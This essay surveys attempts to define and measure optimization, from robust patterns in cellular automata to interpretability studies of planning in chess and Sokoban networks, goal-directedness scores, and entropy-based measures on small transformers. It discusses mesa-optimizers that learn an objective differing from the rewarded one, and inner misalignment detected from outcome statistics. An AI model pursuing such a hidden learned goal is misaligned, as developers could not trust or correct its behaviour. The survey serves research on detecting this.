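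They considered counting the boards in a set, but this can't distinguish the block from the eater. A board with only a block and one live cell outside the surrounding six-by-six square ends as the block alone. There are infinitely many such boards, so the block is robust for a one-board property within infinitely many contexts. The eater's property also contains one board, and it too has infinitely many contexts, because the glider can start at any distance. Counting live cells or measuring the rectangle around them makes the block's target smaller than the eater's.

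Another candidate was the length of the shortest program that describes the whole set. One commenter suggested treating all boards as equally likely and taking the logarithm of the number of boards in a set, which requires a finite grid. Another proposed the fewest live cells from which a board could evolve, but noticed that this fails for infinite contexts. None of these proposals included a calculation for the block or the eater. The verdicts on these two patterns therefore rest on the judgment that absorbing a glider is more interesting than outlasting a stray cell. That judgment is sensible, but it is the part of Flint's definition that most needed to be made exact.

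### Surviving any single change

A commenter on the post who had looked for robust patterns in a book on Life asked whether Life enthusiasts had studied robustness. Another commenter, Oscar, who knew the field well, replied that most patterns are fragile, and that changing almost any cell usually makes them explode into scattered debris. Some patterns are safe from particular threats. For example, nothing behind a glider can catch up with it, because a glider travels as fast as any pattern can spread into empty space.

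Oscar also sketched a pattern that could withstand any single glider. Its outer wall would collapse predictably when hit, and machinery inside would rebuild it. But rebuilding would be so slow that a second glider might destroy the pattern even a million steps later. It was an open problem whether some pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

That seems not to have changed. In 2025, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas still listed such a pattern among the examples they hoped someone would find. They had searched small boards whose opposite edges join, starting from a block and following every single-cell change to the pattern that eventually resulted. On a ten-by-ten board, the search produced 513,875 different patterns, none of them immune. LifeWiki's *Problem* page (as of September 2026) also lists two related open questions. One is whether any bounded pattern can absorb any single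 glider and carry on as before. The other, which Conway posed in 1972, is whether a bounded pattern can keep its central cell from ever changing, whatever surrounds the pattern.

This fragility comes from Life's particular rule. Martínez, Adamatzky and colleagues (2011), in *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton*, studied a rule under which a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly two live neighbours, and a live cell survives if it has two to five. They report that no disturbance can destroy one still life, which fits in a six-by-six square, and they used copies of it as walls for logic circuits.

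An even simpler case comes from rule 77, a one-dimensional world where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A row of alternating live and dead cells stays as it is. If a live cell dies, it and its neighbours are all dead, and the rule brings it back. If a dead cell comes alive, it and its neighbours are all alive, and the rule kills it. *Formation of morphogenetic patterns in cellular automata* (2020) shows that the row recovers from any such change in one step. The row would pass a test of robustness to single-cell changes that no known Life pattern passes, yet few people would call it more of an optimizer than an eater is.

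### Robustness as a number

Krakovna and Kumar (2021) didn't compute a degree of robustness for any pattern, but researchers who study Life for other reasons have. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) added or removed one or two live cells in a large number of patterns and found that resilience was rare. They scored the results in three ways, including whether the pattern came back exactly and how much the result overlapped with the original. According to a reader's summary of the paper, still lifes that ranked high on one score rarely did so on the others, and none was the most resilient to more than one type of disturbance. Even in a world this simple, a ranking by robustness depends on the choice of disturbance and score.

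Vidunas and Vaicekauskas counted the single-cell changes that permanently alter a pattern on an infinite board. They found 25 for a blinker (three cells in a row that switch between horizontal and vertical), 28 for a block, an average of 32 for a glider and 52 for a pond (a stable ring of eight cells). These counts allow a cleaner comparison than the block's survival rate because they don't depend on how much empty space someone includes. They show that the pond is more exposed to single-cell changes than the block, which is hard to guess from the rule alone. But they measure how well a pattern keeps its own shape, and Krakovna and Kumar didn't consider keeping its shape enough to make the block an optimizing system.

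Researchers can work out every possible disturbance in a small enough world. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides the possible disturbances of a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't. *Bittorio revisited* (2019) goes further and maps all the ways a glider and its surroundings can affect each other in small enough versions of Life. This is close to computing a basin of attraction in the 2021 sense, with the glider's survival as the property.

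Tests of recovery have also helped people find new patterns. The Life researcher Mitchell Riley wrote a program to search for still lifes that can interact with an active pattern and then recover, as he told Quanta Magazine's *Math's 'Game of Life' Reveals Long-Sought Repeating Patterns* (2024). Such still lifes can make the active pattern repeat by pushing it back to its starting state. *Game of Life on Archimedean Lattices* (2026), which studies Life on other grids, uses recovery as part of a numerical score in its search. The score rises when a structure regains its shape after a collision and sends out the desired pattern, and falls when debris is left over. Here the researchers know which collision and outcome they want, so they don't need a general measure of size.

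Flint's idea of a target reached despite disturbances fits best where someone sets the target in advance. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) trained the update rule itself, as a small circuit of logic gates, to produce a chosen pattern. It then permanently disabled a large portion of the cells, and the rest still maintained the pattern. In another test, the cells repaired the pattern after damage. The training wasn't designed to produce either ability, so both tests could have failed.

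## Deciding whether a trained network is an optimizer

A developer can read every number in a trained network and still not know whether the network pursues a goal. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan explained why this is worrying. A network trained to choose actions that earn a high reward might learn to do so by running an optimization of its own. The score it optimizes might match the reward during training but differ from it later. Filan wanted a definition that would let the developer find the hidden optimization in the algorithm without running it.

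He argued that definitions based on outcomes can't do this and also give wrong answers. Under these definitions, in which he included Yudkowsky's, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. The bottle cap passes this test because without it the water would probably evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object, and the optimizing happened earlier, when somebody designed it.

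Filan, who got the example from Demski, admitted that it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's account, which also requires "optimizer" to be the simpler description. "Rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler than "optimizer". Filan was uneasy about this defence, because a clumsy optimizer might also be easiest to predict from its source code. The defence doesn't work against his other example, the liver that keeps up its owner's income, because a liver is hard to describe.

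One commenter proposed calling bottle caps and livers "downstream from an optimizer". Filan replied that natural selection would then seem to be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. The commenter thought the real difference between it and an ordinary cap was that it would stay on in far more circumstances, including some where people were trying to remove it. This criterion is close to Flint's definition of an optimizing system, which appeared two years later.

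Filan instead looks at the mechanism. He counts gradient ascent as optimization because he can tell from the algorithm that each step improves the objective a little.

Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case where the outcome test fails in the opposite direction. A fairly good Go player is trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they play badly or vanish. Removing the player would make a win more likely, so by the outcome test the player isn't optimizing for a win. Filan thinks that Flint's definition gets this case right, at least against a weaker opponent. Together with the bottle cap, the case shows that improving an outcome is neither sufficient nor necessary for being an optimizer.

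### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer solely by its internal structure. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A program that compares possible routes and picks the shortest meets this definition. A bottle cap runs no such search, and neither, in general, does a network that classifies images, although training optimized it to make few errors.

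If training produces a network that searches in this way, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. They distinguish this from the objective that the network's behaviour appears to serve. Even a brick has an objective in that weaker sense, because its behaviour can be described as perfectly achieving the goal of acting like a brick. The danger they describe is that the mesa-objective may differ from what the developers rewarded. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It would behave the same way in training whether it had learned to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a network that looks for red things would skilfully find its way to the furniture.

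Hubinger and colleagues also used Yudkowsky's bits, though only in a toy model of when training favours mesa-optimizers. Let P be the bits of optimization that training applies, and let N be the number of situations the network has to handle, each of which needs its own policy. The network does x bits of searching itself in each situation, and training spends f(x) bits to build that ability. Training spreads its remaining bits over all the situations, so each one receives

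(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. One more bit of search is worthwhile if it costs training fewer than N bits. With ten situations, the extra bit has to cost less than ten bits to build, but with a million situations it can cost almost a million. The model therefore predicts more search in more varied environments. It contains no measured quantities, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that many of its assumptions are questionable.

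They also acknowledged that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which, along with the difficulty of interpreting networks, would make it hard to check whether a given model is one. In a footnote, they explained that their real concern is a system that consistently pushes towards something unsafe. They assumed that search leads to such behaviour, but considered it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it. A network could therefore not meet the definition and still be dangerous in the way that motivated it.

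### Selection and control

Demski pressed this point in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues. He divided what people call optimization into two clusters. A *selection* process, such as an algorithm that tests many settings for a network's weights, tries options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. A *control* process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it can't fly several paths and keep the best.

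Yudkowsky's measure is fairly objective for selection but, in Demski's view, very subjective for control. A selection process contains the options and their scores, so an observer can compare the final output with a randomly chosen option. A guided missile, which is a control process, follows only one path, so the observer has to imagine the others and decide what an unguided missile would have done. The objective also may not be written down anywhere in the missile.

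Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but pointed out that a definition based on internal search also excludes thermostats and plants. A plant achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings, although no part of it seems to contain a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of the world and still steer by fixed formulas, though Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work. He thought systems become agent-like somewhere before they start to search. A powerful controller without any search could be badly misaligned, though it wouldn't explicitly plan a betrayal.

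The definition also excludes Wentworth's one-step program, which compares no candidates, although minimizing a function is all it does.

Some systems belong in both clusters. A chess program controls a real game, in which it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by comparing many possibilities internally. Demski considers this kind of internal search the best way we know to build a powerful controller.

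He couldn't find a sharp boundary between the clusters. For example, he considered defining selection as a process where only the end result matters, but evolution, a clear case of selection, looks more like a process where every step counts. He ended the post "somewhat confused" about the issue, though he thought someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one.

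### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues had guessed that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined such a network, taken from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines the network with a search that its programmers wrote, but Jenner and colleagues used only the network, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move in a single pass. Without the search, it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It processes each of the 64 squares separately, so researchers can check what information it stores on each one.

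"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not, because simple pattern recognition was less likely to be enough for these. Each puzzle has a best first move, a best reply by the opponent, and a best follow-up move. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the follow-up before playing the first move.

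The main test was *activation patching*. The researchers changed each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the changed position. If this lowered the probability Leela gave to the correct move, the original activations for that square must have held information it needed.

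The square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares other than the changed square and the landing squares of the first and follow-up moves, the largest effect averaged only 0.55.

They also found a component that often carries information from the follow-up's landing square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a *probe*, a simple model for reading specific information from a network's activations. It identified the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

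Jenner and colleagues concluded that Leela had learned to look ahead. They didn't call it an optimizer, and mentioned mesa-optimization only as a risk that networks like Leela might help people study. They reserved the word "search" for comparing several lines of play, and didn't test whether Leela does this. The experiments therefore left open whether Leela is an optimizer by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues. The experiments also covered only positions where look-ahead was likely to help. The first two moves land on the same square, often because the player sacrifices a piece, in 83% of the selected puzzles and 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

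*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible sequences of moves. These findings strengthen the case that Leela fits the definition of an optimizer. How the network looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

A network's look-ahead mechanism may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. It concluded that preferences learned in training override the look-ahead. So a developer who proved that a network contains a search still couldn't predict what the network will do without also knowing when the search determines the output.

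### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a type of network called DRC to play Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game or a method for planning. DRC updates an internal memory several times before each move. It solved more levels when it had to wait a few steps before its first move, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

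In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the network's memory. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes to read from the memory, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square.

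Together, the answers formed routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some levels it started on an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the network had extra time.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's memory so that it represented never taking the short route and taking a first step along the long one. The change counted as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of a similar size using random probes.

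| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Random control | Box takes the long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the controls for the agent's route varied so much that some random changes must have worked fairly often, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network plans, using something that strongly resembles a search from both ends. They didn't say whether this makes it an optimizer. The part closest to an internal objective is the network's evaluation of its plans, and their evidence for that consisted mainly of examples.

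*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar network with 1.29 million parameters and distinguishes planning from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. The paper defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value.

The researchers found strong evidence that the network forms plans. A probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Changing what the probe read also changed the box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The figure was 82% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a case as a success if the change worked for any direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. The network often walked in circles early in a level, seemingly to gain time for planning.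 About three quarters of these circles disappeared when the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start.

But they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. They also found no correlation between how much waiting a level needed and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

#### A verdict of "yes"

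A year later, largely the same team reached a different verdict in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), this time inspecting the network's memory directly instead of relying on probes. The memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means roughly that a box or the agent will move off that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, whereas erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

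The researchers could then read much of the planning method from the network's weights:

1. The network marks the first steps of possible routes next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend each route by a square at a time, and prefer to continue straight ahead.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
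4. If several directions compete on the same square, the one with the highest number suppresses the others.

In a level with two equally good routes, only the slightly stronger route soon remained active. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active. They found the same main components in four other trained networks. Using their account of the mechanism, they also increased the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which let the network solve a level on a forty-by-forty board although it had trained only on ten-by-ten boards.

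Taufeeque and colleagues stated that this establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They cited Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper but defined a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that "learns to pursue goals via internal reasoning". The 2019 definition requires a search and an explicitly represented objective.

The network seems to meet the search requirement, since it builds competing routes and chooses between them. The objective is less clear. The numbers in the channels act like scores, because they are high for routes that reach a target and negative for blocked ones. But training also penalized every step, and the numbers don't record route length. The network usually takes short routes because these connect to a target before longer ones are complete. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes in a specially built level.

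So the network represents part of its objective explicitly, while its preference for short routes is a side effect of how it builds them. Taufeeque and colleagues' conclusion seems reasonable to me only if partial representation is enough. The 2019 definition doesn't specify how much of the objective has to be explicit, so two researchers could agree on every weight in the network and still disagree about whether it is an optimizer.

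### Goal-directedness measured from behaviour

Tracing a mechanism in this detail takes a lot of work even for a small network. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which followed the 2023 attempt to derive a measure from axioms, proposes an alternative that needs only behaviour. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), scores how much attributing goals to a system helps predict its behaviour.

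Given a utility function U, they first work out how something pursuing U would behave at every level of competence. For each level, they choose the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving the expected utility of that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the real one, and compare it with predicting that every option is equally likely. In symbols,

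MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ sum over decisions D of ( log π′(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

where π is the real policy, π′ is one of the predicting policies, π′(D) is the probability that π′ gives to the choice actually made in the situation at hand, and n is the number of options for that decision. The expectation E is over what happens when the system follows π.

In the paper's simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predicting policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. Predicting at random gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, which is one bit, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

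With random movement as the baseline, Yudkowsky's measure also gives the perfect mouse one bit. But it gives the 80% mouse 0.8 bits on average and the random mouse half a bit, because successes that happen by luck also count. MEG doesn't have this problem. For a single choice like this one, MEG equals the smallest KL divergence from random choice among policies that achieve the same expected utility. This is Garrabrant's idea of least disturbance with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped.

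Rescaling the utilities doesn't change MEG, and MEG is zero if the system can't affect them. Reversing the utilities doesn't change it either, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because avoiding the cheese so consistently isn't accidental either, but they note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent off course. One experiment made good policies worse by replacing between 10% and 90% of their actions with random ones. The score fell towards zero, as it should. The other experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The score fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence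 that the agent is trying to reach the goal.

When nobody knows the system's goal, MEG can also search for the utility function that gives the highest score. In the experiment with larger goals, this version's score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares. An observer who relied on this version would conclude that the agent had a narrower goal than the one it was rewarded for.

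#### What has to be chosen first

The score depends heavily on which variables the observer includes. If a utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model with respect to the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. If the observer leaves out the variable the system is optimizing for, the score may be misleadingly low.

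MEG gives a bottle cap the score of zero that most people expect only if the observer has already decided that the cap makes no choices. A cap with only one option scores zero because the logarithm of one is zero. If the observer instead models the cap as choosing between sealing the bottle and leaking, a cap that always seals scores 0.69 nats, the same as the perfect mouse.

Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, and may be infeasible for large systems. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early decision takes them into different situations. MEG doesn't distinguish search from memorized responses, since it depends only on the policy's choices. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that knowing a network's internal algorithm could help with some of these problems, but consider behavioural measures more practical for now.

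*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how fully a model uses its abilities. The score is the model's improvement over random actions, divided by the improvement it would achieve if it used its abilities fully. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when this was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. A weak model can get a full score by fully using the abilities it has, so the score gives developers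 information that the success rate alone doesn't. But a low score may also reflect the difficulty of combining several abilities, a skill that the separate tests don't measure.

#### Looking at both

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the model's goal was to collect keys.

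Arghal and colleagues used probes to find a rough map in the model's activations, including approximate positions for the model and its goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Behaviour alone can't show whether a model is heading for the wrong place or represents its own position incorrectly, but the map can help to distinguish the two. They concluded that judging a model's goals requires looking at its internals as well as its behaviour, but did not say whether this model is an optimizer.

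### The part played by improbability and recovery

None of these studies used Yudkowsky's measure to judge a network. MEG is the closest, because it also compares a system with chance. However, MacDermott and colleagues used it to score simple policies in a small simulated world, and they didn't set a threshold above which something counts as an optimizer.

Several studies observed the kind of recovery that Flint's definition requires. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that when they stopped forcing a bad plan on the Sokoban network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Bush and colleagues showed examples of their network changing its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. Everitt and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's actions with random ones in some of their tasks. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their mazes and found no significant change in performance,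 although this tests different starting points rather than disturbances along the way.

The researchers treated these results as evidence about planning or goal-directedness, and none of them estimated a basin of attraction. The only outright verdict, that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, is based on how its weights build routes and choose between them, not on improbability or robust convergence.

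## Optimization measured in small transformers

The studies of chess and Sokoban networks looked for mechanisms but didn't calculate how much a network optimizes. In March and April 2024, the independent researcher J Bostock calculated this for a set of very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Bostock collects such work on LessWrong as *Independent AI Research* (2021).

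Bostock's measure compares how spread out the outcomes are under two conditions. In the first, the model responds to each history as usual. In the second, the response is frozen, so the model's response to one history is used for all of them. The score is the entropy of the outcomes with frozen responses minus their entropy with the usual responses.

For example, suppose a dial shows a random number from 0 to 7, and a model chooses a number to add, with the total wrapping round to 0 after 7. If the model always brings the total to 0, the total has no entropy. Freezing the model's response makes all eight totals equally likely, which raises the entropy to 2.08 nats (three bits), and the model's score is that increase. A model that adds 3 whatever the dial shows scores zero, because freezing its response changes nothing.

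The baseline comes from the model's own responses, given at moments other than the ones that prompted them, so researchers don't have to imagine the world without the model. Having to imagine that world was Demski's difficulty with Yudkowsky's measure of how unlikely an outcome is. Researchers still have to decide what counts as the history, the response and the outcome.

### Thermostats and footballs

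Bostock's first version of the idea used a simulated room with a thermostat. The simulation started from nine equally likely combinations of temperature and setting and ran for one step. Bostock then broke the link between thermostat and room by treating their states as independent, and compared the entropy after one step with and without the link. For a crude thermostat, breaking the link made no difference. For a smarter one, the entropy was 1.0 bits with the link and 2.1 bits without it. But breaking the link had already raised the entropy by 0.8 bits before the thermostat could react, so Bostock credited the thermostat with the remaining 0.3 bits. The method failed for continuous temperatures, where the entropy depended on the choice of coordinates and a substitute based on variance always gave zero.

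The next version, "differential optimization", was designed for continuous quantities. It measures how much a small change in the past alters the future when an agent can respond, and divides this by the effect of the same change when the agent is frozen. The score is minus the natural logarithm of this ratio. If an agent pushes a value 80% of the way towards zero, a fifth of any disturbance survives, so the score is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

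*Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*, from December 2023, also uses the ratio to look for an agent's goals. In a football match, the players force the ball towards the goal, which largely cancels the influence of the ball's current position on where it ends up. They amplify the influence of the goal's position, since moving the goal would change where the ball ends up. The post calls the amplified variables "utility-like" and suggests a link to Yudkowsky's measure, because a strong optimizer lets an observer predict the future without remembering much of the past. A commenter objected that a list of the things an agent responds to doesn't reveal what the agent wants. For example, both teams respond to the ball but want it in different places.

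*Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions*, from March 2024, returned to measuring optimization with entropy. If the value starts with a standard deviation of 1, the agent that removes 80% of it leaves a standard deviation of 0.2. Bostock first froze the agent by letting it respond to an unrelated value. This gave a standard deviation of 1.28 and a score of 1.86 nats, which is too high because the misdirected agent adds noise of its own. Holding the agent to one fixed response at a time and averaging the results gives 1.61 nats again. Because the score is the difference between two entropies, it also no longer depends on units.

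### The number game

The transformers learned a sequence that alternates between numbers from 0 to 7 and numbers from 8 to 15. Each number is calculated from the previous 16 by adding one to each, multiplying the results, taking the remainder after dividing by 17, and then taking the remainder of that after dividing by 8. At every other step, 8 is added. A random number replaces the calculated one in 2% of cases, so the sequence is about 98% predictable.

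Bostock trained five models at each of four sizes, from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters, to predict the next number from the previous 20. Bostock then used reinforcement learning, in which the model supplied the numbers from 8 to 15 itself and the rule calculated the number that followed. If this was 0, 2, 4 or 6, Bostock reinforced the model's choice. Bostock did not train on failures, because penalizing them even slightly made the models worse at every task. Bostock repeated this phase with two other rewards, one for 0 and 4 only, and one for every outcome except 3 and 7. Random choices would earn the three rewards about 50%, 25% and 75% of the time, respectively.

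A model has to work out how its number will combine with the other fifteen in the product. Sometimes it can't succeed. For example, if the product of the other fifteen leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17, every choice from 8 to 15 leads to an odd result, apart from the random 2%. The models still did much better than chance on all three rewards. Larger models did better, although they showed signs of overfitting in the first phase of training.

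To measure optimization, Bostock gave each model 200 sequences and calculated the entropy of the outcomes that followed its responses. For the frozen condition, Bostock took the model's response to one sequence, attached it to all the others, calculated the entropy, and averaged over the different responses. Bostock ran the whole calculation ten times and took the mean. As a check, Bostock scored the original sequence rule as if it were a model. The rule scored above zero, which mostly shows that the sequence isn't a random walk. Every model scored at least as high as the rule, and scores rose with model size.

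### From success rate to expected score

Bostock then worked out what score to expect from a model's success rate. Suppose there are n possible outcomes, a share p of them earns the reward, and the model succeeds with probability s. If the model has no favourites among the rewarded outcomes, each of them has probability s/(np). If it also has none among the others, each of those has probability (1 − s)/(n(1 − p)). The entropy with free responses is then

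−s ln(s/(np)) − (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(n(1 − p)))

If all n outcomes are equally likely with frozen responses, the entropy there is ln n. Subtracting the first entropy from the second cancels n and leaves

expected score = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

For a model that succeeds 75% of the time when half the outcomes earn the reward, this is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or 0.131 nats. For the mouse that found the cheese 80% of the time, the formula gives 0.19 nats, which is also its goal-directedness score.

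Under these assumptions, the expected score is also the minimum. A model that favours some rewarded outcomes over others, or some unrewarded ones, has a lower entropy and so a higher score. In Bostock's example, every outcome except 3 and 7 is rewarded, and the model earns the reward in 85% of cases. Its expected score is 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.75) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.25), which is only 0.03 nats because chance alone would earn the reward in 75% of cases. If the model produced only 2, in 85% of cases, and 3, in the rest, the entropy of its outcomes would be 0.42 nats and its score would be 2.08 − 0.42, or 1.66 nats. The rule of the sequence makes such a model impossible, but the example shows that the same success rate can correspond to very different scores.

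Bostock interprets a score above the minimum as a sign of *inner misalignment*, meaning that the model has learned a goal other than the rewarded one. This seems too strong as a general rule. A model that always produces 2 fully satisfies the reward criterion, and it may produce 2 only because that was the first reliable method it learned.

### Identifying the reward

The main result came from scoring every model on all three rewards. On the reward for 0, 2, 4 and 6, models trained for it scored close to what their success rates implied, while models trained on the other rewards scored higher than implied. Success rates alone didn't separate the two groups, because models trained to produce 0 or 4 usually did well on this reward too, and some beat similarly sized models trained for it. Plotting the implied score against the measured one separated the groups for all three rewards, even when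 one reward's outcomes were a subset of another's. Bostock shows this separation in plots but doesn't give an error rate.

A hypothetical model trained on 0 and 4 shows why this works. It produces each of them 37.5% of the time and spreads the remaining 25% evenly over the other six outcomes. It therefore produces an even number 83% of the time, so it appears to succeed at the four-outcome task. That success rate implies a score of 0.24 nats, but the model's actual score is 0.55 nats.

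Looking at the eight frequencies would have shown the same thing sooner, since two of them are 37.5% and six are about 4%. Success rates would also be enough to choose between the three rewards. A model's measured score is the same whichever reward it is compared with, so the reward that fits best is normally the one that implies the highest score. For the invented model, the success rates and the formula give implied scores of 0.55 nats for the two-outcome reward, 0.24 for the four-outcome one and 0.09 for the six-outcome one, without any measurement of entropy.

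If the measured score is far above the highest score implied by any reward on the list, the outcomes follow a pattern that none of those rewards accounts for. The score doesn't identify the pattern, because a model that always produced 3 would score the same 2.08 nats as one that always produced 4. It therefore provides information that a success rate lacks, but nothing beyond the full table of outcomes, with free and frozen responses, from which Bostock calculated it.

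If there were too many outcomes to list, a single number would be more convenient but also harder to estimate. An entropy calculated from the frequencies in 200 samples can't exceed ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, however many outcomes are possible.

### Scores that went wrong

Some models scored below the supposed minimum. Bostock attributed this partly to measurement error and partly to faulty assumptions, in particular the assumption that outcomes are evenly spread when responses are frozen. A slightly uneven spread would lower the score substantially. If the entropy with frozen responses were 2.00 nats instead of the 2.08 for an even spread, a model with an expected score of 0.131 would score about 0.05.

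The method also can't detect learned habits. A model that had learned one response that always worked would succeed every time but score zero. Bostock found that success rates were quite high even with frozen responses and hardly changed with model size, which suggests a milder version of this problem, in which models of all sizes had picked up similar habits from regularities in the data. An uneven sequence might also explain these results.

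Bostock listed other possible baselines, such as a random response, a special "do nothing" response, or the same model before reinforcement learning. The last would count habits acquired during reinforcement learning. Each baseline gives a different score, so the choice is still open.

The frozen success rates came from a second measure, "impact", which is the KL divergence of the free outcomes from the frozen ones. It detects changes that entropy misses, such as a shift from always producing 3 to always producing 4. Replacing p with the frozen success rate in the formula for the expected score gives the minimum impact. Larger models had more impact, but impact was worse at identifying rewards. The six-outcome models did so badly on the other tasks that Bostock couldn't calculate a minimum for them.

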